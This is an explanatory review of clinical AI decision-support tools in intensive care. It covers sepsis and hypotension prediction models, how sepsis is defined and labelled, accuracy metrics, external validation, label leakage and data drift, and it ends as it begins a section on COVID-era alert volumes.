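# AI diagnostic tools in intensive care: validation, oversight, accountability and error

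## What the tools do and what it means for one to adapt

Intensive care units treat a hospital's most severely ill patients. Monitors continuously record heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen levels, laboratory results arrive frequently, and staff log drugs, fluids and observations. No clinician can easily keep track of all this data. Hospitals have therefore begun to install software that combines it and warns staff when a patient appears to be deteriorating, for example from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Most of this software is clinical decision support, which gives clinicians an assessment or recommendation about a particular patient and leaves the decision to them.

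*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (Hadweh, Niset and colleagues, 2025) traces AI diagnostic tools to MYCIN, a 1970s program that used hand-written IF–THEN rules to advise on antibiotics for severe infections. Statistical scores such as APACHE, which estimates a patient's prognosis, spread in the 1990s, and people had to recalibrate them by hand as patient populations changed. Machine learning followed in the 2010s, once hospitals kept their records electronically. A machine-learning model's parameters come from the records of past patients instead of from rules written by an expert.

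Diagnostic models still need recalibration. Makers release new versions and hospitals tune them to their own patients, so the model in use may differ from the one researchers tested. Hospitals, regulators and courts must then decide how far test results for one version apply to the next, and who is responsible for a wrong warning.

### From a blood test to an alert

A model called COMPOSER warns of sepsis at two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes its use at the bedside, and *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the data pipeline of a later version. Nurses' measurements of vital signs and laboratory results go into the electronic health record. Once an hour,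 a program pulls these values, along with the patient's age, medications and existing illnesses, and feeds them to the model, which returns a risk score. If the data differ too much from its training cases, the model marks the patient "indeterminate", a step its designers added to reduce false alarms. Otherwise, the program writes the score back into the record, and a score above the threshold triggers an alert on the nurse's screen.

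The nurse then picks a response, such as notifying a physician immediately, recording that treatment or tests for sepsis are already under way, or recording that nobody suspects an infection. Nurses chose to notify a physician in about 55% of alerts and closed 5.9% without responding. The hospital sent the alert to nurses because they open patients' charts often, whereas an emergency physician with 15 to 20 patients might not open the right chart in time. Nurses received few alerts, about 235 a month in total, or 1.65 per nurse.

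The later version also uses clinical notes. If the score is 0.75 or more, the system sends an alert as before. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the range where the score alone is least certain, a large language model (software trained on text to produce text) searches the patient's notes for signs and symptoms, and a second program uses them to rank possible diagnoses. The system then sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the language model also finds a suspicion of bacterial infection.

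Other products follow similar steps at different intervals. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-record company Epic Systems, scores every adult in the hospital, including those in intensive care, from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch updates its scores hourly and checks every five minutes whether a patient already meets the criteria for sepsis, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025).

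The hospital usually chooses the threshold, not the maker. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that Epic recommended 25 as a starting point for evaluating the second version of its model, but each health system sets its own threshold after local testing. It often runs the model first in "silent mode", in which the software computes scores without showing them to anyone.

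### Sepsis has no single test

Whether an alert was right depends on whether the patient had sepsis, which is harder to establish than it sounds. The current definition comes from a task force of 19 specialists. In *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016) define sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's dysregulated response to infection. For use at the bedside, they added the criterion of suspected infection plus a rise of at least 2 points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score.

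SOFA grades six systems (lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from 0 to 4 each. A patient whose platelet count falls from 160,000 to 90,000 per microlitre of blood gains two points for clotting alone. A patient who develops slight confusion and a modest rise in creatinine, a marker of kidney function, also gains two points, one for each change. Among general hospital patients with suspected infection, those who score 2 or more have a roughly 10% risk of death.

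The criterion is only a proxy for sepsis. Singer and colleagues acknowledged that there is no gold-standard test for sepsis and no clinical measure of a "dysregulated" response. Laboratory and microbiological tests help, but *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026) notes the delays between the onset of illness and the sample, and between the sample and the result.

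Researchers who test a model on tens of thousands of patients must therefore use the records to identify who had sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted an infection as suspected when a clinician had ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order. They then looked for the SOFA rise between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection.

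This makes the sepsis label depend partly on what clinicians do. A septic patient whom nobody cultured or treated counts as not septic, and an alert on that patient counts as a false alarm. An alert can also prompt the orders that define a case, which helps it count as correct. *Descriptors of Sepsis Using the Sepsis-3 Criteria* (2021), a study of British critical care units, applied Sepsis-3 in yet another way. It required new or escalated antibiotics, at least one of them intravenous, and excluded planned surgical patients who arrived on antibiotics.

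The choice of definition affects both how many cases count as sepsis and when sepsis is judged to begin. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts. Under Sepsis-3, 2.9% of encounters counted as sepsis, and the median time from arrival to onset was 4.1 hours. Under SEP-1, the definition behind US hospital quality reporting, the figures were 1.2% and 5.8 hours. Under the definition that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use for surveillance, they were 2.0% and 1.7 hours. An alert three hours after arrival would therefore come before the median onset under the first two definitions and after it under the third.

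The SOFA score used to diagnose sepsis has also changed, with a revised version, SOFA-2, appearing in October 2025. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new scores in 74,615 intensive-care patients with suspected infection. About 10% had sepsis by only one score. Among those who had it by both, the two scores gave different onset times in 39%.

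An alert counted as a false alarm may therefore still be useful. Two clinicians on Shashikumar's team reviewed 50 of their system's false positives and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert fired. The sample was small and the reviewers had co-written the study, but a doctor would probably want to know about many of those 31 patients.

### How to count right and wrong alerts

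Suppose that a model scores 10,000 patients, of whom 4% have or will develop sepsis, and that the hospital has set a threshold.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 1,632 | 1,872 |
| Not flagged | 160 | 7,968 | 8,128 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 240 of 400, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 7,968 of 9,600, or 83%. The nurse who receives an alert cares more about positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition, which is 240 of 1,872, or about 13%. Roughly seven alerts in eight are wrong, and the model still misses 160 septic patients. These round numbers closely match what Wong and colleagues measured for the second version of the Epic model at the University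 of Michigan.

Most of the false alarms occur because sepsis is rare. If 20% of the 10,000 patients were septic, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 1,200 correct flags and 1,360 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 47% without any change in the model. The version of COMPOSER that uses notes had a positive predictive value of 58% in emergency patients, against 25% for the older version. The gain is real because both versions were tested on the same patients, but 18% of those patients were septic, so a hospital with a lower proportion should expect a lower figure.

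The model's measured accuracy also depends on whether hospital stays or individual alerts are counted. The Michigan figures are calculated per stay, and the model's prediction counts as correct if its score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis begins. Nurses, however, see alerts one at a time. When Wong and colleagues instead checked whether sepsis followed within four hours of each score above the threshold, the positive predictive value at Michigan fell to about 2%, and staff would have had to evaluate 69 such scores to find one case.

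Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more patients with sepsis but also flags more patients without it. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not depend directly on how common sepsis is, but it does depend on the definition of sepsis and the mix of patients. The model that Dutta and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 under the quality-reporting definition and 0.85 under the surveillance definition.

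Dutta and colleagues report that the AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline to the mix of patients, because the very sick stand out from the mildly ill in an emergency department, whereas almost everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings and a raised risk. A hospital-wide figure can therefore overstate how well a model performs in intensive care.

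A score can rank patients well without being a probability. A model is well calibrated if, among patients it gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 turn out to have the condition. Epic's 0-to-100 score is not meant to be read as a percentage, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. In the Massachusetts data, the positive predictive value never passed 50%, even at high thresholds that few patients reached, so a clinician who reads the score as a percentage will overestimate the risk.

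### Locked, adaptive and continuously learning models

Adaptation means a change in the model itself. A patient's score may change every 15 minutes as new readings go in, while the model stays the same. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), by Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, sets out the usual distinctions.

A locked model gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. Makers lock models to prevent untested behaviour at the bedside. But patients, equipment and clinical practice keep changing, so a locked model may become less accurate over time.

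A continuously learning model updates itself with each new case or stream of cases. It can follow such changes, but it may also develop behaviour that nobody has evaluated, and there is no natural point at which to evaluate it.

An adaptive model changes in numbered versions, and evaluators can test each one before it goes into use. Burgon and colleagues list the usual triggers for a new version: a known change in the input data, an observed fall in performance, a large stock of new training data, or a technical advance. For example, the COMPOSER team monitors data quality and performance and retrains the model if performance drops below a set level (*Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, 2024).

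Updating any model involves a trade-off between what Burgon and colleagues call plasticity, the ability to learn from new data, and stability, the ability to retain what it learned from earlier data. A maker that updates its model rarely, with large and varied datasets, can reasonably prioritize plasticity. Doing so is riskier with frequent updates, because the model may fit the latest patients too closely and behave unpredictably on others.

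Local tuning does not fit neatly into these categories. Before a hospital starts using a model, the model's parameters are adjusted on that hospital's past patients. For the Massachusetts study, Epic fixed the model's structure, inputs and training settings. The health system matched those inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. The parameters did not change during the test. Even if each tuned copy is locked, two hospitals running the same product under the same version number can have different models. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had tuned theirs, so the study could not show how the untuned model would have performed.

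### What is on the market

The FDA had authorised 1,016 AI-enabled devices across all of medicine by May 2025, according to Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026), in *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*. Their own search, which covered Europe as well as the United States, found 26 products approved for intensive care.

| Main task | Devices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
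| Track or predict deterioration other than sepsis | 11 | Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index (low blood pressure); U-Care Renal (acute kidney injury) |
| Detect or measure something on a scan or X-ray | 7 | HealthPNX (collapsed lung); Critical Care Suite (position of a breathing tube) |
| Analyse heart tracings | 4 | RhythmAnalytics; PMcardio |
| Predict sepsis | 2 | Sepsis ImmunoScore; BIAlert Sepsis |
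| Display data or coordinate other tools | 2 | WAVE Clinical Platform; aiOS |

Nearly all of these tools do one narrow job. Freyer and colleagues found no approved intensive-care device built on a large language model or meant for a broad range of tasks. They describe such tools as "fixed or minimally adaptive", but they were describing the class as a whole and did not check each product's update history.

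The list doesn't include every tool that hospitals use. The team compiled it from a web search and checked it against official databases and manufacturers' pages. It omits the Epic Sepsis Model, although Epic told Wong and colleagues that 731 hospitals were running the model's second version in August 2025. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, but Freyer and colleagues think intensive-care tools often don't meet the conditions for the exemption.

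In current practice, a sepsis model adapts when its maker issues a new version, when a hospital tunes it before launch, or when a local team retrains it after its accuracy slips. Continuous learning at the bedside remains mostly a proposal. The closest equivalent in the intensive-care literature is reinforcement learning, in which a program refines a treatment strategy by trial and error. The best-known example, the "AI Clinician" for fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis, derived its strategy from old records, not from live patients. Hadweh and colleagues say such systems have rarely reached the bedside because of computational complexity, safety concerns and the difficulty of integration.

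## Testing a model on patients it was not built on

A machine-learning model usually does well on the patient records it was built from, because its developers fitted its parameters to those records. A fair test has to use other patients. Researchers can choose those patients in several ways, and the choice determines how much a hospital considering the model can learn from the result.

The easiest option is to hold back some of the original data. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), a team at the Charité hospital in Berlin did this with a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will develop sepsis within six hours. They trained the model on 64% of MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of US intensive-care stays, used 16% to choose the model's settings and kept 20% for the test. The AUROC on the held-out patients was 0.84.

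A held-out test can show that a model has learned more than the quirks of its training patients, but not that it will work elsewhere, because the same staff treated both groups with the same equipment and habits. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a lactate test, a common blood test in suspected sepsis, only when they are already worried. A model can learn to treat the presence of a lactate result, whatever its value, as a warning sign, and this will work on the held-out patients too. The Berlin team's model used markers for missing measurements as inputs, and the team acknowledged that such markers may reflect one hospital's practices.

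Researchers can also test a model on patients who arrived after the training period ended. This is closer to real use, because the model will be used only on later patients. It shows whether the model stayed accurate despite any changes since then, but only at the hospital that supplied the data.

External validation tests a model at a hospital whose data were not used to train it. The Berlin team applied their model, without retraining it, to records from eight of the Charité's intensive care units, covering 2012 to 2021. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67, meaning that the model ranked an hour shortly before sepsis above an ordinary hour about two times in three, down from five times in six. The cause of the fall is uncertain, and some of it may come from a change in how suspected infection was defined rather than from the patients. The Berlin records contained no microbiology data, so the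 team counted an infection as suspected if a patient received antibiotics daily for at least three days, whereas the usual rule also requires a culture.

A silent run tests the model on a hospital's live records before clinicians see any scores. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, recommend this as the minimum before any clinical use. The model runs on data that arrive late or incomplete, as they will in practice, and the hospital can count how many alerts each threshold would produce. Because clinicians don't see the scores, the scores can't change treatment and so can't affect the outcomes used to judge them. For the same reason, a silent run can't show how clinicians would respond or whether patients would do better.

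### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on pooled data from three health care organisations. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. The penalty discourages large weights during training, so the model doesn't fit chance patterns too closely. Epic told its customers to expect an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

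In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan, which had supplied none of the training data. Hundreds of US hospitals had already installed it. Across 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, the model had an AUROC of 0.63.

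The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Many of the 843 septic patients the model flagged did not need the alert, because clinicians gave all but 183 of them timely antibiotics. An alert was most likely to help those 183, who made up one in every 38 patients flagged.

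Epic objected to the researchers' description of the model as secret. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company said administrators could see the full formula and inputs on their own systems, and customers could find accuracy figures on its website for users. This access helps hospitals that have already bought the software, but does little for outside researchers or for hospitals comparing products before signing a contract.

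Later tests also found that the model performed worse than Epic had reported. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested version 1 in two county emergency departments in Texas (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). Sensitivity was 14.7%, positive predictive value was 7.6%, and the median lead time was zero minutes.

Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health, a New York health system, then searched for external validations of Epic's prediction tools published between January 2018 and August 2025. Three studies of the sepsis model qualified, covering 11 sites and 922,754 hospital stays. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, was entirely below the range that Epic reported. Results for single hospitals ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

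The pooled figure comes from fewer independent sources than the number of patients suggests. Nine of the 11 sites come from one study of a single hospital network, and the other two are both the University of Michigan. The two Michigan studies cover overlapping dates, so the pooled figure probably counts many hospital stays twice.

The differences between hospitals matter more to a buyer than the average does. Patel and colleagues calculated that 99.7% of the variation reflected real differences between sites rather than chance, and they warn that the average will not describe any particular hospital. In the nine-hospital study, AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at two hospitals where fewer than 5% did. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also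 did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to pick out among very sick patients, which is also the reason Dutta and colleagues gave for weaker results in intensive care.

Some models perform nearly as well in outside tests as in the developer's data. Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death on the ward, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 in the Northwell analysis, against 0.80 in Epic's data. A model that estimates the risk of death in intensive care scored 0.89 in its one external test, against Epic's 0.90.

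Epic replied that the meta-analysis mostly concerned first-generation models. That is a fair point for sepsis, since all three pooled studies tested version 1. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson said that hospitals can tune the current sepsis model to their own patients and that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems. That study, by Wong and colleagues, found a higher AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2, but also large differences between institutions and many false alarms. Epic's reply does not explain why version 1 scored so much lower in other people's tests than in its own.

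### Three sources of the gap

Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the 2021 study, traced the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. Billing practices differ between hospitals and even between departments, so a model trained on billing codes is partly trained to predict who gets billed for sepsis. A septic patient whose chart lacks the code is counted as not having sepsis in both training and the maker's own tests.

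The Michigan team still used diagnosis codes, but not on their own. They counted a patient as septic if the patient met the US surveillance criteria, or had a diagnosis code backed by two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Epic has since changed the definition, and Dutta and colleagues report that version 2 of the model was trained on Sepsis-3 cases.

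Epic also included antibiotic orders among the model's inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics for suspected sepsis has already reached the conclusion the model is supposed to suggest. The order raises the patient's score, so if sepsis is later diagnosed, the model appears to have predicted it. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

Epic's choice of onset time made the leak worse. According to Singh, the company dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, but patients most need an alert when clinicians have missed it.

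Even with a sound label, a test can give a model credit for scores that came too late to be useful. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which suggested that a clinician was considering sepsis. Among patients with sepsis, 85% had such an order before they met the formal criteria. The team then calculated version 1's accuracy three times, on the same patients and with the same definition of sepsis.

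| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The rows differ only in the cut-off time. The fall from 0.87 to 0.62 is larger than the gap between Epic's figures and the 2021 result, so timing alone could explain that gap. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUROCs for version 1 range from 0.47 to 0.83, and differences in timing help to explain that range too. When only scores from before treatment were counted, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

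It is harder to say how much of this comes from the antibiotic input. Kamran and colleagues suspected it played a part, and they built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. For predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, the AUROC was 0.62 for Epic's model and 0.60 for the simple one. Before the first order, it fell to 0.47 for Epic's model and 0.51 for the simple one. The larger fall for Epic's model fits the idea that it relied on clinicians' actions. But tests seem to have mattered at least as much as drugs, since its AUROC was 0.55 before the first order for antibiotics or fluids and 0.49 before the first order for a culture or lactate test.

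The simple model had no access to orders, so it could not have relied on this leak, but it still scored 0.51, no better than chance. A typical septic patient's record contained 22 clinical orders at the time of the first order and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. Predicting sepsis before any clinician suspects it may be very hard for any model that works from so little data.

The Michigan figures may also be somewhat too low. Kamran and colleagues judged each hospital stay by its highest score. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, and their later scores didn't count. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, which gave them many more chances to reach a high score by luck. The Berlin team warn about this effect, and in their data the AUROC calculated this way rose when they cut the records of patients without sepsis to matching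 lengths. The effect probably contributes to an AUROC below 0.5.

Kamran and colleagues' decision to exclude scores that came after treatment orders is also debatable. A doctor may order a lactate test or fluids for reasons other than sepsis, and an alert that arrives after the order could still speed up the antibiotics, so some of the excluded scores might have been useful. The study's strictest test measures only whether the model detects sepsis before the staff do.

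Patients can also meet the formal criteria for sepsis later than clinicians would want to start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read written versions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Written cases are tidier than those on a busy ward, and the clinicians knew they were in a study, so they may act differently in practice. Even so, a model that warns three hours before a patient meets the definition could still be four hours later than the average time these clinicians chose.

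These problems need not affect every model equally. Dutta and colleagues found little or no fall in accuracy for version 2 when they counted only scores from before treatment orders. The gap also appears beyond Epic's adult model. In *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), researchers tested a commercial model in two children's emergency departments. Its accuracy fell below the vendor's figures once they accounted for the threshold in use and when the alert appeared.

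### The Hypotension Prediction Index

Blood pressure is much easier to label than sepsis because the monitor records it directly. A model that predicts it can still make errors because of how its training cases were chosen. The Hypotension Prediction Index, from the device company Edwards Lifesciences, analyses the pressure wave in a patient's artery. It scores from 0 to 100 the risk that mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat, will fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Clinicians and researchers most often use a threshold of 85. The index's developers reported an AUROC of 0.95 for predictions five minutes ahead. Much of the evidence on the index comes from operating theatres, with a smaller share from intensive care.

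In *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) thought that the published curve looked too good. At one threshold, the index appeared to catch more than 60% of episodes with almost no false alarms. They found a likely explanation in how the developers selected their examples. For positive examples, the developers used the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode of low pressure, whatever its value, and for negative examples, the midpoint of a 30-minute period in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. Any reading below 75 mmHg in the data therefore had to be a positive example.

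If a patient's blood pressure stays at 70 for an hour and never drops below 65, a bedside alarm would be false. The developers left periods like this out of their data, so the rule "warn whenever the pressure is below 75" could never give a false alarm in their test. Enevoldsen and Vistisen argue that training would have pushed the model towards this rule and away from the other features of the pressure wave. The resulting index would largely repeat the current blood pressure, which the monitor already shows.

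They couldn't inspect the proprietary algorithm, so they applied the same selection to simulated blood pressures and found that a modest predictor produced a curve with the same suspicious shape. They also looked at eight later validation studies. Six had used the same selection or showed a similar curve. One study by another team had avoided the problem and found an AUROC of 0.77, though from only 77 episodes. Only one of the eight had compared the index with current blood pressure. The index did markedly better (0.93 against 0.81), but its curve had the suspicious shape and the curve for blood pressure did not. In an accompanying editorial, Wijeysundera (2022) called for rigorous validation free of selection bias.

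Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) replied in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*. Five of the 14 authors were Edwards employees, and most of the others had received fees from the company. The team reanalysed data on 2,022 patients from nine earlier studies; 17% of the patients were in intensive care. They first repeated the original selection. Then they went forwards through the usable readings, one every 20 seconds, and checked whether low pressure followed, without excluding pressures between 65 and 75. They also tested current blood pressure in the same way.

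| Minutes ahead | Index, original selection | Index, forward analysis | Current blood pressure, forward analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

Davies and colleagues concluded that the index predicts low blood pressure well and that the original method had made little difference to the AUROC. Their results support both conclusions, but current blood pressure predicted it just as well at every interval, which supports the critics' main point. Enevoldsen and Vistisen had proposed judging the index by how much it improves on the blood pressure reading, and by that standard these data show no benefit.

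*The hypotension prediction index is equally effective*, a study of 100 patients during non-cardiac surgery, also found that the index had no advantage over methods based on blood pressure alone. A review, *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, cites a rank correlation of 0.99 between the index and blood pressure in 100 such patients. Davies and colleagues had reported a looser link, with blood pressure explaining 77% of the variation in the index. The two figures are compatible because two measures can rank readings almost identically without rising and falling in proportion. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so an index that ranks readings almost exactly as blood pressure does will have almost the same AUROC.

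*Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension* tested the index in 282 patients who were breathing without a ventilator, 86% of them in intensive care, and found an AUROC of 0.94. This high accuracy doesn't settle the dispute either, because a score that only restated the blood pressure could produce a similar figure. To show what the index adds, a test needs to compare it with blood pressure.

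The index may still be useful as an alarm. In *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) note that randomised trials found less hypotension when clinicians used the index. But if the critics are right, a hospital might get the same benefit by setting its ordinary blood pressure alarm somewhat higher.

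### Sepsis Watch at Summa Health

Duke's Sepsis Watch kept its accuracy when it moved to another health system. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied the model to 205,005 emergency department visits at Summa Health, a community health system, in 2020 and 2021. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites, a much narrower spread than the 0.54 to 0.72 for version 1 of Epic's model. They concluded that Sepsis Watch can move between regions and populations with little change in performance.

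The Summa result isn't directly comparable with the results for Epic's model, because the Epic studies in the Northwell analysis followed patients admitted to hospital, while the Summa study covered everyone who came to the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues found lower accuracy in intensive care than in the emergency department, so the Summa result can't be used to predict accuracy in an intensive care unit. Some people who had helped introduce Sepsis Watch at Duke were also authors on the Summa study, so the study tested the model in a new place but without a fully independent team.

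Valan and colleagues also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. Unlike the AUROC, it falls when the condition is rare. It ranged from 0.177 to 0.252 at the four sites, so even with an AUROC above 0.9, most patients Sepsis Watch flagged at a typical threshold would not have had sepsis.

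## Why accuracy changes once a model is in use

Even a locked model's accuracy can change over time as patients, treatments and record-keeping change, which researchers call drift. Clinicians also change outcomes when they act on the model's warnings. The resulting errors are harder to detect, and retraining can make them worse.

### Patients, practice and records

COVID-19 brought hospitals a large group of patients unlike any in their models' training data, and the group kept changing. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) studied 431,017 stays at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Among patients with sepsis from the coronavirus, mortality fell from 33.4% in the first quarter of the study to 14.9% in the last. Among those with presumed bacterial sepsis, it stayed at about 14.5%. A model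 trained to predict death using only the earliest patients with coronavirus sepsis would have overstated the risk for such patients in late 2022 by a factor of more than two.

Ordinary changes in intensive-care patients are smaller. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) compares heart and breathing rates from 2008–2010 with those from 2020–2022 in MIMIC-IV, the US dataset on which the Berlin team trained their model. The averages changed only slightly, though by more than chance would easily explain. The spread of breathing rates also changed, which could reflect differences in the patients or in how staff charted the rates. The comparison did not test whether these changes made any model less accurate.

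A model's accuracy can also change when treatments, equipment or policies change. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, point out that better ECMO technology could improve the survival of patients whom an older model rates as nearly hopeless. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* explains that if a sepsis model relies on lactate orders, a rule requiring more frequent tests will make those orders a weaker sign of sepsis.

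Sometimes only the records change. The intensive care units that supplied the MIMIC datasets switched charting systems in 2008, from CareVue to MetaVision. The models in *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026) use 30 types of treatment record, such as drugs and ventilator settings, from the older system and 35 from the newer one. Some inputs to a model built on one system may be missing from the other.

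In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital on each year of MIMIC-IV from 2008 to 2019, then tested each model on every year. The models generally did worse when the training and test years fell on opposite sides of the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes, even though the team had grouped both sets of codes into common categories and the share of patients who died stayed stable. MIMIC-IV conceals exact dates, so the team could date admissions only to within a year, which they acknowledge may exaggerate the break. Hospitals tend to finalise these codes after discharge, so the result matters less for bedside warnings than for research models.

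### How much accuracy models lose

Old training data do not always make a model much less accurate. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong's public hospitals, trained a separate version of a model to predict death on each year's data from 2008 to 2017, then tested every version on patients from 2018. The AUROC was 0.85 for the version trained on 2008 data and 0.88 for the 2017 version. The 2013 version did best, by a very small margin.

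A model's calibration can fail before its AUROC does. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four models at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch, during which nobody altered them. One was a sepsis alert used in the emergency department and on ordinary wards.

| Sepsis model | Before launch | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
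| Calibration slope | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

A calibration slope of 1 means the predicted risks are spread as widely as the real ones. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with the highest risks too high and the lowest too low. In the first six months the model's ranking of patients by risk hardly changed, but its slope had already dropped, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have noticed little.

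The loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing and late data, such as unentered vital signs and pending laboratory results, than with changes in patients' demographics. This correlation comes from four anonymous systems, none of them in an intensive care unit, and can't prove that the missing data caused the decline. Hospitals could still use missing inputs as an early warning because they can count them immediately, whereas it took 3 to 14 days to establish which patients had sepsis.

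### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

A sudden change in the patient population can make a model hard to work with before anyone has measured its accuracy. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

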